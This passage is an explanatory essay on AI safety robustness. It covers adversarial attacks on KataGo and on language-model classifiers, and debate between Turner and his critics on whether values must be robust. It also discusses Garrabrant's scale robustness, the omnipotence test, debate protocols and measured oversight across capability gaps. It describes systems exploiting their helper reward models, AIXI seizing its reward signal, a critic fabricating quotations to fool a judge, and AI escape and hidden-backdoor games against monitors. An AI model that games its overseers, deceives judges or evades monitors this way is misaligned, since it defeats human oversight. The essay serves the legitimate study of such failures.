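|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions of the kind KataGo had lost | never lost to the original opponent | lost up to 92% of games to a retrained version of it, which needed only 8% of the computing power used for the defence |
| Nine rounds of training an opponent and then training KataGo against it | lost only a few per cent of games to the opponents it had practised against | lost 81% of games at a superhuman level of search, to an opponent that needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
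| A different type of neural network | had no practice against them | lost to the same general kind of strategy |

The opponent that won 81% of games became less effective when the defender searched more deeply, but another opponent still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. Amateurs quickly learn to handle the pattern behind this weakness, so the failure wasn't due to the difficulty of the game.

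These experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and the opponents could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked during training. The experiments don't establish how easily anyone could exploit a current system in another field. But they refute the idea that superhuman performance against ordinary opponents is enough for robustness, even in a game where robustness should have been unusually easy to achieve.

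### Does robustness grow with model size?

Language models allow a more systematic test because developers release the same kind of model in many sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, published at the ICML conference in 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested two families of models: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained the models on classification tasks, such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review is positive, and then ran automated attacks on them. An attack succeeded if it made a model misclassify an example that the model had previously got right, so robustness was measured separately from ordinary accuracy. On clean emails, the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate and the largest 99%.

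Before any training against attacks, size helped on some tasks and not on others:

- On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
- On spam, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful.
- On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

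Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed, except on a test of whether chat models would refuse harmful requests, where larger models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues think this is because those models had already been through safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

They then trained the models in rounds, each time creating 200 new attacked examples and training on a mixture of attacked and clean data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power. When the attacks differed slightly from those in training, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. No model kept reliable protection against attacks that differed more.

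Attackers can also use more computing power. Howe and colleagues calculated how much an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, given how much the defender has used for training. For every model size they studied, doubling the defender's computing power less than doubled the amount the attacker needed. As an invented example, suppose each doubling multiplies the attacker's requirement by about 1.41. After ten doublings, the defender is using 1,024 times as much computing power, and the attacker needs only 32 times as much to keep the same success rate.

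But larger models also took more effort to attack for a given effort in defence. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more effort than defending it. This is an extrapolation from experiments that mostly used classifiers and only one kind of defence, while commercial developers probably combine several. The results don't support the claim that scale will solve the problem, or the claim that it can't. At the sizes Howe and colleagues tested, though, the attacker had the advantage, and they write that over a decade of research has yet to produce a reliable defence.

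### Does safety need robustness on every input?

A public chatbot needs some robustness because a few of its many users will try to break it. The need is less clear for a powerful AI system working for people who don't want to break it. In 2023 a participant in an online forum asked whether the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust, and if so, where the adversary comes from. The questioner argued that a system trying to break its own safety properties is already unsafe, so somebody must have made a serious mistake earlier.

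Arbital's *AI safety mindset* partly agrees. It says the AI won't be an adversary if everything goes right, but that this is a big assumption, and designers need something like the scrutiny used in computer security to make it true.

Several people answered the forum question by pointing to the system's own search. If one part of a system proposes plans, another part scores them, and the system carries out the plan with the highest score, then a thorough search will find any terrible plan that the scoring part mistakenly gives a very high score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with the scores as the proxy, and it can happen even if nothing in the system is hostile.

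How much this matters depends on how many plans the system considers. Suppose that one candidate in a million has a flaw of this kind, that the candidates are independent, and that a flawed plan always gets the top score. The chance that n candidates include at least one flawed plan is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. For a thousand candidates this is 0.1%, and for ten million it is 99.995%. The scoring rule is the same in both cases. A developer who watched the smaller search a hundred times would probably see nothing wrong.

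People who doubt the need for robustness reply that humans manage without it. Following our values surely leads to bad decisions in some situations, but we don't spend our lives looking for the situation that would mislead us most. A person who weighs five plans a day for 80 years considers 146,000 plans. If one plan in a million is flawed, that person has about a 14% chance of ever meeting a flawed one, which gives the reply some support. But one participant imagined a genie that writes a 30,000-word book to convince you, as strongly as any book could, that it contains the solution to alignment. You would probably believe it, whether or not the solution was any good. This suggests that humans aren't robust either, and get by partly because nobody searches that hard for arguments to fool them.

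Alexander Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, developed the case against robustness furthest. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike when they are young. As the second child gets cleverer, he finds more ways to get a high rating without the work, and his mother can prevent this only if her ratings are right for every plan he could think of. The first child has no reason to use such tricks, because he can see that they don't involve working hard.

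Turner therefore thinks of values as influences on decisions, not as scores to maximise. An influence can serve its purpose even if it is "nonrobust", meaning that it fails in some situations. He gives the example of a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he loses his temper. If the man knows this about himself and cares about his wife, he will stay away from the house. His kindness isn't robust, but his choices keep the bad input out of the reachable set.

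Critics responded that this moves the problem to an earlier stage. Suppose developers want a system to value diamonds and reward it for making them, but a few of the "diamonds" they reward are only pictures. The system may come to value pictures of diamonds as well. It will then have no reason to avoid plans that produce pictures, because by its own standards those plans aren't mistakes. Even a system that values real diamonds might look for cheaper ways to make them, and one of these might introduce impurities. It would then have to decide how impure a diamond can be, and the search for savings would keep giving it a reason to accept more impurities.

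Turner answers that values needn't be perfect. Someone who loves sweets has thousands of small habits to do with sweets, and would still love sweets after losing a few of those habits. He also argues that an agent that maximises a score looks for errors in the score, while an agent that cares about diamonds tries to avoid errors about diamonds, though it may still make some.

The disagreement is partly about the figure of one in a million. If Turner is right, an agent that understands its own weaknesses will avoid flawed plans, so such plans will be rarer among those it considers than among all possible plans. A search that aims for high scores would instead make them more common there.

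| Flawed plans among those considered | 1,000 plans | 1 million plans | 10 million plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| one in a million | 0.1% | 63% | 99.995% |
| one in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |

On these figures, an agent that avoids 99.9% of the flawed plans can consider ten million candidates with a 1% risk. It could run that search about 69 times before the cumulative risk reached 50%. One critic pointed out that choosing from a short list is not safe in itself, because something must already have selected the plans on the list.

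Turner seems right that a safe agent doesn't have to behave well on all possible inputs. But his argument relies on the agent recognising its own errors, and an agent can't recognise an error that is a success according to its values. The agent still has to behave well on the inputs its own search produces.

### Main systems and helpers

Turner's second child is a reasonable picture of how developers train many AI systems. One model produces behaviour, and another model scores it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls these the main system, which acts in the world, and the helper, which assists in training or checking it. The report gives its own subjective ratings of how likely the main system is to exploit the helper under different approaches:

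| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a model that has learned to predict human ratings | medium | high | high |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone | medium | high | high |
| Imitation of human examples | medium | low | low to medium |
| Amplification, in which a model trained by imitation solves harder problems by putting questions to copies of itself | high | low | medium |
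| Auditing tools that only inspect the main system | low | medium | low to medium |

The incentive to fool the helper is high when training maximises the helper's score, because fooling it then counts as success. The incentive is lower for auditing tools, whose verdicts don't feed directly into training. Some pressure remains if developers abandon training runs that fail the audit and keep those that pass. Imitation avoids most of this pressure, but it doesn't take a system much beyond human ability.

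This distinction narrows where robustness matters most. A main system with good goals isn't necessarily dangerous just because outsiders can sometimes fool it, especially if it can repair its own weaknesses. But if the helper is easy to fool, the main system may never acquire good goals. A flaw in the helper can also affect every robot that developers train with it, whereas a vandal with a RESUME label can set one robot moving.

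FAR.AI's report put the chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives at 20%, the chance that they would solve it afterwards at 45%, and the chance that they never would at 35%. These are personal estimates from March 2023. The report counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, even if someone could still trick an AI into giving away 10% more than it should in a trade. It expressed more enthusiasm for methods that would keep working when some of the models involved were exploitable, partly because few people were studying them.

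A helper needs to correctly judge only the plans that the main system actually proposes, not every possible plan. Training keeps changing which plans the system proposes, because it favours whatever raises the helper's score.

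## Safety at every level of capability

Training also makes the main system better at finding plans, so a helper that judged last month's system well may misjudge this month's. A claim about every level of capability must remain true through such improvements, as long as the agent's goal and its way of choosing stay the same. The claim that the warehouse planner halts was true with 13 steps of look-ahead but false with 14. An agent's abilities also needn't improve together, so a robot may get better at thinking up plans without getting better at predicting what people will think of them.

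### Robustness to scale

In 2018 Scott Garrabrant distinguished robustness to scaling up, to scaling down and to relative scale.

A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the agent being too weak to do something. Garrabrant's check is to imagine that the agent achieves the maximum of whatever it is optimising for. For the warehouse planner, that means finding the highest-scoring route in the whole building. This exposes the detour behind the shelving immediately, without anyone having to guess how far ahead next year's planner will plan.

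Robustness to scaling down means that an agent's safety doesn't depend on it being capable enough. Any system works less well with less ability, so the aim is for it to fail gracefully. Garrabrant's example is an AI that predicts people and takes only the actions that the predicted people would approve. This is fine if the predictions are perfect, but if they are poor, the errors can multiply as the system combines many predicted people, until it pursues something close to a random goal.

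A design is robust to relative scale if its safety doesn't depend on its parts being about equally strong. If developers improve only the part that suggests plans, for example, that part may find plans that exploit weaknesses in the part that checks them.

The approval example is worth working through. A robot draws up delivery plans, predicts which of them the operator would approve, and carries out the best-paying one of those. The operator would forbid ten possible plans, such as driving through a crowded break room, and all ten pay more than any permitted plan. The robot therefore does something forbidden if it misjudges even one of the forbidden plans it has thought of. If its errors are independent, the risk could change with capability like this:

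| Robot | Forbidden plans it thinks of | Chance of misjudging each | Chance that it carries one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| middling | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| strong | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| all-knowing | 10 | 0% | 0% |

A developer who tested the weak robot and proved a theorem about the all-knowing one would get good news both times.

Commenters on Garrabrant's proposal disagreed about how much each kind matters. One was less worried about scaling down, because developers could check that a component is well above the level at which the system would fail. In the robot example, developers would measure how often the robot misjudges forbidden plans before letting it drive, which is possible if the testers can think of the same plans as the robot. The same commenter thought developers would often have good evidence about the parts' relative strength, since one training update rarely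 changes much. Another replied that in a game with different roles, training may improve play in one role faster than in the other.

One objection, from the study of complex systems, is that properties that look independent of scale usually hold over only some orders of magnitude. The warehouse planner takes the corridor at depths from 8 to 13, which is less than a doubling. If this objection is right, "at every level" will seldom be literally true of anything tested, and it is better to state the range. Someone else feared that people would scrap flawed ideas that others could have repaired. Garrabrant had allowed for this, writing that we may have to depend on systems that aren't robust to scale, but that we should then know we are doing so and avoid pushing them too far.

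### The omnipotence test

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a stricter version of the check for scaling up. In his *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, described on Arbital, developers consider whether an AI would stay aligned, or at least fail safely, if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If it might then do something destructive, they should treat this as a bug, however unlikely the sudden gain in power is.

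The argument is that developers can't be confident about the upper limits of an advanced agent's knowledge or options, so safety shouldn't rest on their guesses. Arbital gives the analogy of a rocket whose software would crash if four planets lined up. Even if the next such alignment were a hundred years away, NASA would conclude that the program handles some general case wrongly.

The test also changes what people build. An AI that passes it would notice its own new capabilities and wait for approval before using them, so safety would not depend on programmers reacting fast enough to press a pause button when its power grows unexpectedly. Physical barriers, such as a cage that blocks radio signals, would be a second line of defence.

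Earlier, an engineer got the warehouse planner back into the corridor by lowering its reward for a delivery from 50 to 14. Because the building has only two routes, this works at every depth of look-ahead, but it still fails the omnipotence test. A 12-step route outside radio range would score 14 − 12 = 2, compared with 1 for the corridor, so the robot is safe only because no such route exists. This criticism is fair, since somebody may move the shelves and create one.

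The approval robot passes the test because, if it knew everything, it would know what the operator forbids and would never do it. But the middling version does something forbidden 65% of the time. The test can expose a bad design, but passing it is little evidence that the weaker versions, which developers will have to run first, are safe. Arbital also recommends that an agent choose only from kinds of plan that its users have cleared. This would help the weaker versions more than the test does, because a robot that had to ask before trying any new kind of plan would ask about the break room.

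The comparison with NASA also has a weak point, because planets do line up, whereas nothing will ever be omniscient. Arbital's answer is that a failure in an impossible case usually reveals a fault that matters in possible ones. That is convincing when the AI is already searching for a way around a security measure and hasn't found one, but less so for differences in capability between parts of a system. A commenter on the page asked whether a design must stay safe if one subsystem becomes omniscient while the others don't, and doubted that huge differences would arise unnoticed. The reply was that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that part or shut down.

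### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power first

The omnipotence test checks a finished design. A related method, which MIRI's researchers have used, starts from the same extreme case to find a design. *Unbounded analysis* illustrates this method with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He also argued, wrongly, that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997, but Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what work a chess program has to do.

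The main argument for the method is that anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with less. This is sound, because a program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one. Another argument is that exact definitions prevent people from evading criticism. Once Hutter had written AIXI as a formula, nobody could answer "I didn't mean that" when critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its reward signal. A more speculative argument is that stronger agents may have fewer quirks. Early chess programs played in ways that reflected their particular algorithms, while modern ones mostly seem to play good moves.

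*Unbounded analysis* also describes how the method goes wrong. Since no one can run the code, some mistakes go unnoticed for longer. A researcher may hide the difficulty in a symbol, for example by adding a term for "the value of all effects on the agent's own hardware" without saying how to calculate it. A researcher may also make assumptions that remove the difficulty. For example, safely approving a successor is trivial for an agent that can simulate the successor exactly, but such an agent must be larger than anything it approves, so it could never approve an improvement.

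The approval robot has the last of these problems. Its rule is to take the highest-reward action the operator would approve. This seems to solve the problem only because it assumes perfect prediction, which leaves out the hard part, acting safely on uncertain predictions. Unlimited computing power wouldn't make the predictions perfect, because the robot would still lack data about the operator. Chess is a misleading comparison, because a cut-down approval robot drives through the break room, while a cut-down version of Shannon's program only plays worse and loses some games.

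The recommended remedy is to write down what the assumptions ruled out and make handling it a new requirement. In this case, the robot's chance of doing something forbidden should stay below a stated limit even when it misjudges people at a stated rate. Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent with this kind of requirement in mind. Their pessimistic agent asks its mentor when its worst-case prospects look bad.

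### The orthogonality thesis

Would a sufficiently intelligent agent come to want the right things by itself? If so, developers would only have to worry about the lower levels. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from 2012, denies it. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. In the notation used earlier, with g for a goal:

∀c ∀g ∃d: an agent of design d at level c has the goal g.

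The "almost" leaves room for exceptions. A very simple program can't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent whose goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. For most goals, though, the thesis is plausible. If an engineer rewards the warehouse robot for minutes spent behind the shelving instead of for deliveries, the same search will optimise for those minutes just as efficiently. Yudkowsky (2015) illustrates this with AIXI, which maximises whatever reward signal it receives.

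The thesis implies that we can't rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals, but not that intelligent agents will be dangerous. Because it is an existence claim about each level of capability, it equally implies that an agent with a safe goal is possible at every level. It doesn't establish how often training produces safe or dangerous agents.

The order of the quantifiers matters here too. The thesis allows a different design at each level of capability, so it doesn't imply that any one design will keep a safe goal as its capability grows. The approval robot also shows that a goal that is harmless at one level can lead to accidents at another.

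Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) mention the thesis in *AI safety via debate* when discussing the worry that developers might train complex behaviour in a simulated world that has little to do with human goals. Such training could be much faster than asking people for feedback, even if the result was unsafe. A safe method therefore has to be competitive with faster ones, and they intend their own proposal to get as much as possible out of a little human judgment.

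### Debate between perfect players

In one proposal, two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system said the most useful true things, and each system is trained to win. For example, the question might be where the judge should go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about both places, because the debate follows a single line of argument to a point that is easy to check. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

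Irving and colleagues prove that an idealised debate, in which the judge is a fast, fixed algorithm and the debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power, can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, Alice might announce how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion). She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after 30 halvings a single number is left, which the judge checks to see whether it is prime.

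The theorem covers only debaters at the highest level of capability. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play nearly optimally will be nearly honest, but they call this "far from a solid argument". They also say the debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Training one network to play both roles keeps their strength similar, though the speaking order may still favor one of them. The judge must also be reliable, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.

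Their experiment used handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of an image, while the two debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. Its accuracy with debate fell to 74.4% if the debater arguing for the wrong digit didn't have to commit to a particular one at the start. The debaters could reveal only real pixels, so the experiment tested misleading selection but not false statements.

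### When neither debater can find the flaw

Suppose two debaters are asked whether a 600-digit number is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. Both can learn from a quick test that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which, so he will probably challenge a true one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also came up in earlier experiments with debate.

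A Bob with unlimited computing power would factor the number and win. Debate therefore resembles the approval robot, with a proof that applies at the highest level of capability and problems that arise below it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which the honest side wins with limited computing time, but the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every piece of it works.

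In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed Bob's job instead. Alice, the prover, still splits the question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. That claim becomes the next question, and human judgment settles the last round. If Alice named the right direction, her reward depends on how far off Bob was.

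In the example with ten ranges, suppose exactly one range contains a factor. Bob can give each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will most likely pick a true claim, in which case Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about 0.01, so she earns very little by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

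The proof requires honest arguments to be ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all of 100 claims being true, ρ is 100.

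The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice is right but has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, much as a conservative program checker rejects some safe programs. If she is wrong, Bob can still win on average.

| | Original debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters' computing power | unlimited | limited; the estimator needs a certain multiple of the prover's |
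| Debaters' play | optimal | trained until the prover does nearly as well as it can against an estimator that responds nearly optimally |
| Judge | a fast algorithm that gets the final statement right | human judgment that gets the final question right |
| Honest argument | any | stable, and made of claims that the prover can really answer |
| Result | the right answer to any question in PSPACE | right answers to most questions of the kind used in training |

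This comes much closer to a guarantee at every level. The theorem applies to any set of strategies for the prover, weak or strong, and states what the estimator needs relative to that set. It is robust to scaling up in Garrabrant's sense as long as the estimator's capability increases along with the prover's.

Keeping pace could require a very large estimator. The bound on its size includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The bound also grows with 1/η², where η is the extra reward a dishonest prover might collect. With ρ = 4 and six levels of debate, counting the original question, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4⁶ = 1/4,096. To ensure that dishonesty earns less than honesty, η must be smaller than that, which makes 1/η² more than 16 million. A smaller estimator might work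 in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also does not provide a way to find the estimator. The proof builds it by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run the procedure, and training would have to find the estimator some other way. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the theorem. The paper leaves open what happens if the human judgments are systematically wrong.

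### Measuring oversight across a gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight depends on the difference in capability. They had language models of varying strength play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. In this system, which is also used in chess, a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost. They measured general capability with a public ranking of chatbots.

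They then fitted lines to the ratings and estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points more capable in general:

| Game | The overseer's task | Who benefits from greater capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers identify a hidden killer | both, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | a judge decides which debater is right | mainly the judge | 51.7% |
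| Backdoor Code | a reviewer spots a hidden fault in a program | both, the opponent more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | a monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | mainly the monitor | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks best partly because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. In the code results, more capable models did better because more of the faults they wrote worked, not because they were better at hiding a working fault from the reviewer.

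Engels and colleagues also calculated whether it helps to cross a large gap in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. Suppose a point of general capability is worth a point in the game for both sides, and the overseer would lead an equally capable opponent by 800 points. The target is 1,600 points above the first overseer. With n steps, the opponent's lead at each step is 1,600/n − 800, and their formula gives these chances:

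| Steps | Success at each step | Success at all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 9 | 97% | 78% |
| 16 | 98% | 75% |

Smaller steps help a great deal up to a point, after which the added chances to fail outweigh the gain. The benefit comes from the overseer's large advantage at equal capability. If the opponent has the advantage instead, the overseer is more likely to lose than win at every step, so a single step is best.

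The games are simple, the models deceived because a prompt told them to, and planning an imaginary escape doesn't test whether a model could escape. The estimates are most useful as a warning that the same gap in capability can matter far more in one task than in another.

Later experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which only one side argues, on 976 answers to programming problems. With a judge much smaller than the debaters, debate scored 0.140 higher than consultancy on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a judge the same size as the debaters, the difference fell to 0.033, because the stronger judge needed less help.

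*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate during training, with an AI model as the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first speaker answer the critic restored accuracy nearly to the level a stronger judge reached without that extra turn. They also describe a critic that convinced the judge with fabricated quotations instead of checking the mathematics.

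*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides of the debate. The judges were people without expertise in the subject and eight AI models, some very small. Only the people reliably used the debate to correct themselves. If this result holds, weak AI judges are poor substitutes for people in such experiments, and an AI overseer in a chain might be weaker than a person in the same position.

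All of this is still research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Stopping at physical and computational limits

If no agent can be omniscient, a safety guarantee could cover only agents up to the most capable one that physics allows. Chaos limits what any agent can predict, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially and better measurements extend forecasts only a little. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by about ten days, and a million times more precisely by about twenty. Weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after roughly ten days. Parts of the brain can also behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this limits predictions of what a person will do.

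Such a limit may prevent the approval robot from reaching the bottom row of its table, where it makes no misjudgements, in any decision that depends on how people will feel weeks later. A proof about the all-knowing robot would then not apply to any robot that anyone could build.

The limit also does little to contain a dangerous agent. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for a whole game, but she can keep it in parts of the table where she can still control it. Similarly, an agent can correct its plans as it goes, or choose plans that don't depend on long forecasts. The ceiling on capability is also very high, since no law of physics seems to forbid a computer system that does the work of trillions of clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal.

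Computing power limits agents more tightly. An agent is boundedly optimal if its program does at least as well, in a given class of environments, as any other program that the same machine could run. Bounded optimality is a more realistic ideal than AIXI. Models of limited reasoning also explain some habits of real minds that would count as irrational under models of unlimited reasoning.

A machine with limited hardware can still behave in ways it couldn't have worked out for itself. If the warehouse robot's computer can look only 12 steps ahead, its planner will never find the detour. But if the class of environments contains only this building, the boundedly optimal program has the detour written into it. That program doesn't search at all, and it earns more than the planner. Developers could find such a program by training on a much larger computer, then copy it to the robot. A guarantee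 based on hardware therefore has to cover every program the small machine could run, including those that larger machines found.

### Guaranteeing only the next step

A more modest guarantee says only that a system at one level can safely oversee the next level up. Developers would prove or test it again at each level, and never have to reason about agents far beyond those they have. The difficulty is that the risks accumulate, as they do when an agent keeps exploring. If failures are independent, these are the chances that every step succeeds:

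| Reliability per step | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

If each step has a 99% chance of success and a new model arrives every month, a failure becomes more likely than not in less than six years. Engels and colleagues contrast oversight, which has mostly had only qualitative guarantees, with nuclear reactors, for which the American standard is less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation.

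Independence is a strong assumption, and the real risk could be higher or lower than the table shows. If all the risk came from a single flaw that was either present from the start or absent, 100 steps would be no more dangerous than one, and the chance of success would stay at 99%. But oversight may get harder as systems improve. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and grows by a tenth with each step, the chance of getting through 20 steps is 56%, compared with 82% if the chance of failure stays at 1%.

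Making the steps smaller doesn't remove the problem. If every training update counts as a step, the model rarely gets much stronger in one step. But for a million updates to have a 99% chance of all going well, each can have at most about a one in a hundred million chance of failure, and no test could confirm a rate that low for each update.

Catching failures and undoing them would help more. If developers noticed and reversed nine out of ten failures, a reliability of 99% per step would become 99.9%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. To do that, they would have to test each overseer before it supervises its successor, using checks that don't rely on the overseer.
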